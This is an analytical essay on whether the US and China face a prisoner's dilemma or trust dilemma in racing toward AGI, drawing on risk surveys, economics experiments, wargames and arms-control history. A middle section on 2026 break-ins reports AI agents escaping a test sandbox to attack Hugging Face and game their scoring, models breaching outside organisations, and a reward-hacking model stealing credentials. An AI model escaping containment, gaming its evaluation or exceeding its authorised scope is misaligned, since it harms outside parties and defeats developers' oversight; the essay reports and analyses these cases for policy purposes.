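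Even a representative sample would not turn these opinions into a measured probability, because different wordings produce inconsistent answers. In 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5%. The median was 10% for a version that asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI, even though the general question included those disasters. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation for the difference. Wording affects predicted dates even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2098.

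Other groups also give much lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median risk of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The question left out disempowerment, which may explain some of the difference. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. AI Impacts calls the researchers' answers rough estimates, but defends collecting them because governments base decisions on some guess about the future whether or not they ask for one.

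Insiders' estimates are higher and harder to interpret. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which approached people through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. International Business Times reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an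 unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that these predictions are too vague to be disproved. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the most common scenario, in which an AI system designs a lethal virus. He told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that the effort would fail unless every physical step happened in the right order and under the right conditions. His argument weighs more against rapid extinction by plague than against permanent loss of human power, which the surveys also cover.

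The models use the chance that a state causes a catastrophe if it races, and how much lower that chance would be if it held back. Survey respondents estimate the total risk, so even a reliable answer would be the wrong number, because it includes a guess about whether anyone builds AGI and whether governments step in. A researcher who expects strict regulation might say 5% and still think a race would be far more dangerous. Williams's estimate has the right form because it is conditional on nobody slowing down, but it is one person's view.

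The survey question closest to the issue of restraint is which pace of global progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Under the 2023 wording, respondents assume that any change of speed affects all projects equally, so the question almost compares mutual restraint (R) with a mutual race (P). In the 2024 round, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" grew from 5% to 9% in a year. About a third of these researchers apparently believe that humanity would do better if everyone sped up. If governments shared that belief, they would be in a deadlock and would have nothing to negotiate.

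### What these figures do to the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues justify their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing by noting that 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and that an older survey found a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Neither figure implies a 15% risk, because the share of researchers who hold a view is not the probability of the event. Still, 15% happens to fall between the median and the mean of the 2024 survey round.

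The next table treats the survey figures as if they were risks from racing and puts them into the formulas. It assumes two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1, σ = 0.1) and keeps the speed gained by racing at its original level, whatever the risk. C is again the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

| Risk from racing | Where the figure comes from | A state matches a rival's pause if C is at least | A state pauses alone if C is at least |
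|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 101 | 455 |
| 3% | AI experts, 2022 (median) | 11.9 | 55.3 |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 10% | AI researchers, 2024 (median) | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| 18% | AI researchers, 2024 (mean) | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| 70% | AI researchers, 2023 (top of the middle 90%) | Any value | Any value |

In every row, a state matches a pause once the risk from racing exceeds about two-fifths of the largest risk it would accept to turn certain defeat into certain victory. Restraint therefore makes sense to an official who believes the superforecasters only if that official would refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for such a victory, whereas one who believes the median researcher of 2024 need only refuse a 26% chance.

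No survey measures C, the harm from an AI disaster. Roussel and colleagues argue that its perceived value is rising, and they cite polls in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity and 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This concern may reflect how likely or how soon people think a disaster is, rather than how bad they think it would be. The polls are better evidence of political pressure. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll, taken after the warnings of September 2026, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. An American president who wanted an agreement would probably have voters' support, but we can't tell from these polls whether a Chinese leader would feel similar pressure.

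In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, restraint depends on the chance that AGI arrives before a rival can respond, so the forecast dates matter. At the end of 2024, the researchers' median estimate gave an even chance of AGI by 2042, or about 4% a year if the chance is constant. With the game's invented payoffs and year-long rounds, that is low enough to sustain an agreement if restraint has a higher payoff than racing before AGI arrives. If racing has the higher payoff in that period, the agreement fails at 4% a year. It would still hold for people who expect AGI soon, since an even chance within three years is about 21% a year. A government that accepts the researchers' median date should therefore care most about Tegmark's claim that tool AI delivers most of the benefits.

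### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke out of an isolated environment during a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

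Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Both cases involved security breaches at outside companies and then drew political attention, including questions to OpenAI from senators of both parties.

The July agents acted against their developers' intentions, but this was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened. Their aim also seems to have been only to understand the test better. OpenAI had set them a hacking task, so their skill at hacking was expected, but it is surprising that they used it outside the test and that hundreds of them took part.

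Both cases weaken the assumption that a developer will quickly notice when its systems misbehave. If OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents' work, a foreign government might need longer to notice a breach of an agreement. In the models that unfold over time, slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. The cases can't be used to estimate how often AI systems escape, since that would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble. They also don't settle whether developers could contain an AGI.

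Anthropic's experiments suggest one way such behaviour can arise. According to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Anthropic trained a model in a setting where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system, the part of training that scores its behaviour. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated environment, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. These tests were controlled, and Hubinger says the risk from today's models is low, though he has fears about the next decade. He worries that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is close to Tegmark's premise about timing.

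The incidents therefore justify a somewhat higher estimate of the risk from racing. A reader who began at 5% might reasonably move towards 10%, but the break-ins alone don't justify moving from 0.38% to 50%. It is unclear how much they changed the views of researchers in general. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, published on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that almost 40% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 wanted to slow the most advanced systems. That is slightly more than the 34% in the 2024 AI Impacts round, but the questions and samples differ too much to show a trend.

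### Whether competition erodes safety

Every suicide race argument assumes that rivals take less care than they would alone, and many specialists agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and they placed competitive dynamics among the five sources of the most severe expected harm over the next five years. The experts also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

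The clearest documentary evidence is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to how a leader behaves in Roussel and colleagues' model, where pausing against a racing rival makes sense only for a state that is well ahead. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first".

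OpenAI, by contrast, has repeatedly paused or delayed its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent evaded its restrictions in a training run on 20 September, the company paused further training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* took that as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while others thought such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

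Tegmark's claim that no player can pause alone is therefore false for companies over a few weeks, though it may still be true over the months or years that solving the control problem might take. The pauses were short, they followed embarrassing failures, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra between them. When a company's agents attack strangers, the company itself also faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has reason to pause even if its competitors don't. The danger in a suicide race, by contrast, falls on everyone, and a company that ignores it avoids all the losses that caution would bring.

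Irving thinks companies exaggerate the extent to which this is a coordination problem, and says they could simply stop. The events of 2026 give him some support, because OpenAI did stop for a while and stayed in business. But nobody can observe how careful either company would have been without rivals, and a government that fears military defeat has more to lose from a pause than a company that fears losing customers.

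### The American lead and the size of the prize

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run it.

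The British figure measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, not how far China trails the United States. The two lags are related because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, but American companies publish open-weight models as well. A Chinese laboratory may also have a better system that it hasn't released, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back. The gap between the best systems in each country could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between published ones. Both estimates also predate most of the models released in 2026.

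Roussel and colleagues' model measures the capability gap on the same scale as the safety that a racing state gives up, so a lead in months must be converted to that scale. One way is to ask how much time a state saves by skipping precautions. Suppose the leader has a seven-month lead and takes every precaution while the laggard races. If skipping precautions saves seven months, the laggard exactly cancels the lead. If it saves only three, the leader stays ahead. Nobody has measured this saving, so the next table tries three values. It uses the 10% risk from the 2024 survey and leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

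| Time saved by skipping precautions | Both race | Result for intermediate values of C | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | C below 4.5 | Trust dilemma (4.5 to 8.2) | C above 8.2 |
| 7 months | C below 4.7 | Leader pauses, laggard races (4.7 to 5.4) | C above 5.4 |
| 3 months | Never | Leader pauses, laggard races (below 6.5) | C above 6.5 |

The size of the lead hardly affects the laggard's willingness to match a pause. Matching requires a C of between 4.5 and 6.5, which means that China would have to refuse a gamble with more than a 13% to 18% chance of catastrophe, even to turn certain defeat into certain victory. The level of risk matters much more. With seven months saved, the C at which both states pause rises from 5.4 to 11.7 if the risk is 5%, and falls to 2.5 if it is 18%.

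These figures assume that the winner takes everything, but there is less evidence for the value of winning than for any other input. The surveys of researchers offer a hint. In the 2024 round, roughly 70% thought that authoritarian control of populations through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues warn that such ratings mix how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. The question also concerned rulers controlling their own people, while an American official who wants to win the race is thinking about foreign domination.

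Winning the race might not protect democracy either. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That risk lowers the expected payoff of a US win for anyone who favors the United States because it is a democracy.

### Where the inputs place the two states

With a risk of about 10%, a lead of about seven months and a winner who takes everything, neither the prisoner's dilemma nor Tegmark's harmony game is certain to apply. If both governments consider a catastrophe only two or three times as bad as a safe win is good, they will usually both race. If they consider it ten times as bad, they will both pause in all three rows of the table. At values in between, they face either a trust dilemma or a situation in which Washington would stop and Beijing would not.

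The case for a trust dilemma is stronger than it appears in the table. In a real moratorium, where a paused state builds nothing, even the leader would not stop first unless the loser's system were also dangerous. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they would do best to hold back together, but each would need good evidence about the other. Based on the 2024 survey's figures, two governments that take loss of control seriously and also fear defeat are most likely to be in this position.

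Respectable estimates of the risk run from below 1% to 70%, a range wide enough to include every other game. A risk below 1% makes a prisoner's dilemma almost certain, while a risk of 70% makes unilateral restraint sensible. Better measurement of the American lead would do very little to settle which game applies. Knowing how Beijing views the danger would help more, since whether a joint pause is possible depends on how much the laggard fears AGI. AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment than other researchers, but Asia is much larger than China, and researchers' views may differ from the Politburo's.

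## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

A government that knew its payoffs exactly might still not act as game theory predicts. In a trust dilemma, the theory doesn't give a unique prediction, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Economists have watched thousands of people play games with the same structures for money, and other researchers have had officials and experts act out an AI race.

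### Groups that face a common disaster

The closest laboratory match to a suicide race is the collective-risk game. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested it on 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their savings with a probability they knew from the start, which was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

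A fair share of the target was €20, so a student who paid that much in a successful group kept the other €20. In a group that paid nothing, each member could expect to keep €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

The students therefore responded to the size of the risk, roughly in line with the theory. But even when the risk was 90%, and cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing, half the groups failed. Most of those missed the target narrowly, so their members had contributed nearly all the money needed to be safe and then usually lost the rest of what they had.

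The students were right not to give up €20 for certain to avoid a 10% chance of losing €40. Their refusal doesn't show that governments would ignore a 10% risk of losing control of AI, because an official who thinks a catastrophe would be many times worse than holding back faces a different calculation.

### Why an unknown threshold does more harm than an unknown loss

Everyone in that experiment knew how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested some players who didn't. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The instructions didn't mention climate change, so the results apply to any danger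 with a threshold.

A quarter of the groups played by those rules. For another quarter, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 after everyone had chosen. For the third quarter, the wheel instead set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, and for the last it set both. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

| What the players didn't know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average proposal (chips) | Average purchase by the group (chips) |
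|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Not knowing the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation, but not knowing the threshold made it collapse. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, the players bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four groups still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

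This happens because the unknown threshold turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Under the experiment's rules, one player receives the following payoffs, in euros, when the other nine all contribute or all refuse. Contributing means buying 15 chips when the threshold is known and 20 when it is unknown, which is an equal share of the best total for the group.

| Threshold | Everyone contributes (R) | Refusing while the others contribute (T) | Nobody contributes (P) | Contributing alone (S) | Game |
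|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known (150) | 12.50 | 2.75 | −4.00 | −9.25 | Trust dilemma |
| Unknown (100 to 200) | 10.00 | 17.00 | −4.00 | −14.00 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When the threshold is known, each player is indispensable, because if one drops out of a group that would have bought exactly 150 chips, everyone loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one chip fewer raises the chance of that loss by one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15 per player. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. It costs €1, so the buyer loses money even though the group gains.

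Uncertainty about the loss has no such effect because every player is still indispensable. Dropping out saves a player €5.25 at most, and even the smallest possible loss is €10.

Nobody knows which AI system would be the first that its developers couldn't control. Suppose a state gains 2 from each step in capability it takes, and each of two states loses 150 in a catastrophe. If both knew which step would cause the catastrophe, neither would take it. But if every step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, a state expects to lose only 1.5 by taking the next one, so it goes ahead, although the two states together expect to lose 3. After 69 such steps, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two governments that both fear catastrophe could cause one through a series of choices that didn't look reckless.

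The result is a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, because the firms in their model know where the safety threshold is. Developers who have to guess where it is would find the strategy much harder to follow.

Two features of the experiment probably make the problem look worse than it is for Washington and Beijing. A student bore only a tenth of the harm done by buying one chip fewer, while a state in a two-state race bears about half of the harm it does to the pair. The range of possible thresholds was also very wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups would succeed when the range was narrow and fail when it was wide, and their results strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the last expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower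 than about 16 chips. Better tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore do little for cooperation until they narrow the uncertainty enough, and then suddenly increase it a great deal.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper on the same kind of game, notes that people cooperate more when facing even an uncertain threshold than when facing only gradual harm.

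Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm in the students' experiment, but that is less reassuring for AI than it seems. Every loss on the students' wheel was large enough to be worth avoiding, whereas some estimates of the risk from AI are too low to justify restraint.

### What talking achieves

The game with a known threshold is in effect a ten-player stag hunt in which players can message each other before choosing. Of the 200 students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two bought far fewer, and each caused a group of ten to miss the threshold. When the threshold was unknown, players proposed higher targets than the other groups did, but 82% broke their pledges, or 75% if the loss was unknown too. In the follow-up questionnaire, students said they had meant their proposals to motivate others.

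Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not affect the sender's payoff and binds nobody. They expect cheap talk to work if it is both self-committing and self-signalling. A promise is self-committing if the person who makes it would want to keep it once the others believed it. It is self-signalling if only a person who meant to keep it would want to make it. A promise to hold back in Grace's trust dilemma is self-committing but not self-signalling. A state that intends to race gets −1 if its rival holds back and −6 if its rival races, so it would also want to promise restraint.

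That ought to make such promises worthless as evidence, but people seem less suspicious than the theory predicts. In a review of earlier experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg report that communication greatly helps players reach the better equilibrium of a coordination game, even when they can exchange only written messages that aren't self-signalling. Communication helps much less reliably in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where it works best face to face in small groups or together with punishment.

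Players may not need to promise each other specific amounts. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a version of the collective-risk game in which volunteers, in groups of three, seven and eleven, could share only how they felt and what they expected. Even this limited communication got groups to act.

Summits and declarations could do real good if the US and China are in a trust dilemma, but would mostly produce broken promises if they aren't. The students in the experiment faced an easier version of the problem than governments do. They each made one choice and learned the result immediately. A €20 attendance fee covered any losses, whereas a government that believes a false promise about AGI can't count on similar protection.

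### Repeated play for money

Economists have tested the repeated prisoner's dilemma more thoroughly than almost any other game. The review *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; printed in 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. After each round, the game ended with a probability that the players knew, and the chance that it continued acted as the discount factor, δ.

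The prospect of future rounds makes people cooperate more, but mainly after practice. With one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% raised the predicted rate of cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game. In their fifteenth game, the same change raised it from 20% to 81%. The United States and China will race to AGI only once, so the first-game result is more relevant to them, although both governments have had practice in other kinds of arms control.

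People also don't always cooperate when an equilibrium permits it. By the seventh game, 49% of players opened with cooperation in treatments where patient players could sustain it, compared with 14% where they couldn't. In some treatments that allowed cooperation, almost nobody cooperated. Cooperation depends heavily on S, the payoff for holding back alone. S doesn't appear in the usual condition for a stable agreement, but it matters a great deal to a player who isn't sure what the other will do.

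Economists capture this with a stricter test called risk dominance. They ask whether a player should cooperate if the other is equally likely to follow a grim trigger or to defect for ever. The answer is yes if

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the racers' payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an agreement can in theory last once δ reaches 0.5, but it passes the stricter test only at 0.75. A state would need to be 80% confident that its rival meant to keep the agreement at δ = 0.6, but only 20% confident at 0.9. Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the stricter threshold from 0.75 to 0.67, which is a reason to make second place survivable that the standard theory does not include. By the seventh game, 56% of people opened with cooperation in treatments that passed the test, compared with 16% in those that failed it. Passing the test does not guarantee cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates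 only where the conditions were very favourable.

Real players do use the conditional strategies in the formal models. Most followed one of three strategies: always defecting, the grim trigger, or tit for tat, which starts with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. Players also learned from past partners. If their last partner had opened with cooperation, they were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game with cooperation, even though they were usually playing someone else.

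When players know which round is the last, cooperation tends to collapse as that round approaches. This supports Abraham and colleagues' worry about two governments that agree on when AGI will arrive. However, none of these experiments offered a prize that ended the game and protected the winner from retaliation, so they did not test the hardest feature of the AI race.

### Acting out the AI race

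Simulation games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their scenarios are more realistic and their players better informed. The best-documented is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments such as those of the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, as they compete to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was later given fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports tests of the game at more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants.

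Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games over four years and drew on them for *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). Races made the simulated world less stable. Cybersecurity was critical to AI development, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. This fits the trust dilemma quite well, because players in a pure prisoner's dilemma would have little reason to keep looking for agreements, and players in a harmony game wouldn't need them.

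The paper isn't independent evidence, though, because its authors ran the games it describes. An outside party interviewed them in a structured way, which helps against selective memory but can't show whether a pattern came from the players or from the game's design. If the rules make unsafe AI likely to end in disaster, players will discover that racing is dangerous. The paper reports the facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, not the results of an experiment that varied one rule at a time.

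TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is some evidence about how such people behave when they believe that the first state to reach AGI will gain enormous power. The higher odds of invasion are only the moderator's opinion, which shows how much a moderator can influence a game.

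RAND's more recent "Day After AGI" exercises examine only the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots. In the exercises, participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, chaired by a simulated national security adviser, and recommend a response to a crisis. This can expose gaps in American planning, but it can't show whether an offer of restraint would persuade Beijing, because no participant decides for China whether to accept it.

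Exercises with serving officials from both countries would be far more informative about trust, but there is no well-documented example. An American who plays China shows how Americans expect China to behave, and the dispute is partly about whether that expectation is correct.

### Advice from AI models

Officials may also ask AI models what to do. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken, and the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39% of cases. When a defence minister had to decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 2%. Racing is a selfish player's best move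 in that game, so a low score isn't necessarily bad advice. The stag hunt results are more troubling, because both sides do best by cooperating and the models still did so only 57% of the time on average. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested and may behave differently. In an earlier wargame, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that simulated players run by language models agreed with human experts on only about half of 21 possible actions, and that results for the rest depended partly on which model the researchers used. Two governments in the same crisis could therefore get opposite advice because they used different models.

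## Past cases of rules made at home and then agreed between rivals

Tegmark's plan relies on a historical claim as well as game theory. In *The Hopium Wars*, he cites drugs and aircraft as products for which countries set national standards first and aligned them later. Countries did sometimes follow that order, though more slowly and less neatly than he implies, and mostly where neither had a military stake in the other's rules.

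### Drugs and aircraft

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was a harmony game, in which the law was worth having whatever other governments did, so nobody needed a treaty. The law mainly protected American patients, and a rival that tolerated dangerous medicines would harm its own patients and gain no means of threatening the United States.

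Drug companies later tired of repeating the same trials for each market. In 1990 regulators and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan set up a body to align their requirements, and China's regulator joined in 2017. Tegmark is right about the motive, but the body came 52 years after the American law. If AI took as long, a similar body would not exist until the late 2070s. Until then, national rules would survive on their own only if each state preferred restraint even while its rival raced.

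In aviation, an international agreement came before US federal law. Aircraft cross borders, so governments care about foreign standards from the start. In 1919 governments meeting in Paris agreed that aircraft flying between their countries must have a certificate of airworthiness. The United States never ratified that convention and had no federal law on air safety until 1926, when the industry wanted one to win the public's confidence. A second convention, in 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets minimum standards for national regulators to apply. The Soviet Union didn't join until 1970. The United States now enforces the standards by barring airlines from opening new routes to the country if their home regulators fall short.

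Researchers who design international bodies for AI have borrowed from both civil aviation and arms control, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Aviation is a good model for the risk that an unsafe product harms its owner, but not for the fear of a rival whose product works.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. Substitutes were cheap, so the ban cost little. Most European governments accepted weaker limits, and growing use in refrigeration, foams and solvents offset much of the American cut. Governments did not agree to halve production of the main CFCs until the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and they later agreed to end production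 entirely.

American officials calculated in the 1980s that deep cuts in CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that they would be worth their cost to the United States even if no other country made cuts. American producers had already lost the spray-can market and expected more domestic rules, so they came to prefer a treaty that bound their European competitors too. This is the best historical support for Tegmark's sequence, since a national rule gave a powerful industry a reason to want an international one.

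Smaller countries had less reason to join. Suppose a country loses 2 by giving up CFCs and gains 1 from the ozone its own cut saves. It does better to stay out, whatever others do. The protocol changed this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. If an outsider loses 3 from those restrictions once most countries have joined, and nothing before then, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The negotiators also made sure that no country had to go first, by having the protocol take effect only when at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Rich countries later paid for poorer ones to switch, and China joined in 1991.

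Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production of CFCs, but anyone with the right instruments can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. The breach took years to notice but did not ruin the agreement, because the ozone layer changes slowly and the violators gained only money.

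Trade measures would be most useful in the last step of Tegmark's plan, when Washington and Beijing press other countries to follow. They are less promising between the two powers themselves, since the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and China has continued to develop AI.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and asked for nothing in return. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the United States could deter an attack with its nuclear arsenal. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also mostly have helped poorer states. The administration therefore thought the United States was better off without biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with the Soviet Union among its sponsors.

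This was the sequence Tegmark recommends, and it failed badly. The convention did not provide for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet leadership was expanding its own programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but didn't learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

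Inspectors would have had a hard job. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Governments later negotiated over an inspection system, but they argued about commercial confidentiality, biological defence research and export controls. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

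This case counts more heavily against the suicide race argument than any other. The Soviet leadership knew from Sverdlovsk that the programme endangered its own citizens, and continued it anyway. American restraint did not persuade Moscow to stop either, and some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader may pause while the laggard races, as the Soviet Union secretly did. This did the United States little harm only because nuclear weapons still deterred a biological attack. Hunter Ash argues that a state that gave up AGI might have no such deterrent.

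### The test ban of 1963

The nuclear rivals had more success in areas where they could observe each other. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over Bikini atoll with almost twice the force its designers expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes how such accidents turned fallout into a public issue. Near misses may have less effect. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control. The AI break-ins of 2026 fall between an accident and a near miss, since they did real damage but did not make people sick as the fallout did.

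In March 1958 the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but it reserved the right to resume if others kept testing. The United States and Britain continued, and the Soviet Union resumed. From November 1958 all three countries refrained from testing without a treaty. This moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961. The United States began testing again two weeks later.

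A complete test ban failed because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert.

Both sides then agreed to a partial ban. On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere, a promise recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *328. Editorial Note*. Three weeks later Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests and covered the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where both governments thought their existing systems could detect a violation. Negotiators finished the treaty within ten days.

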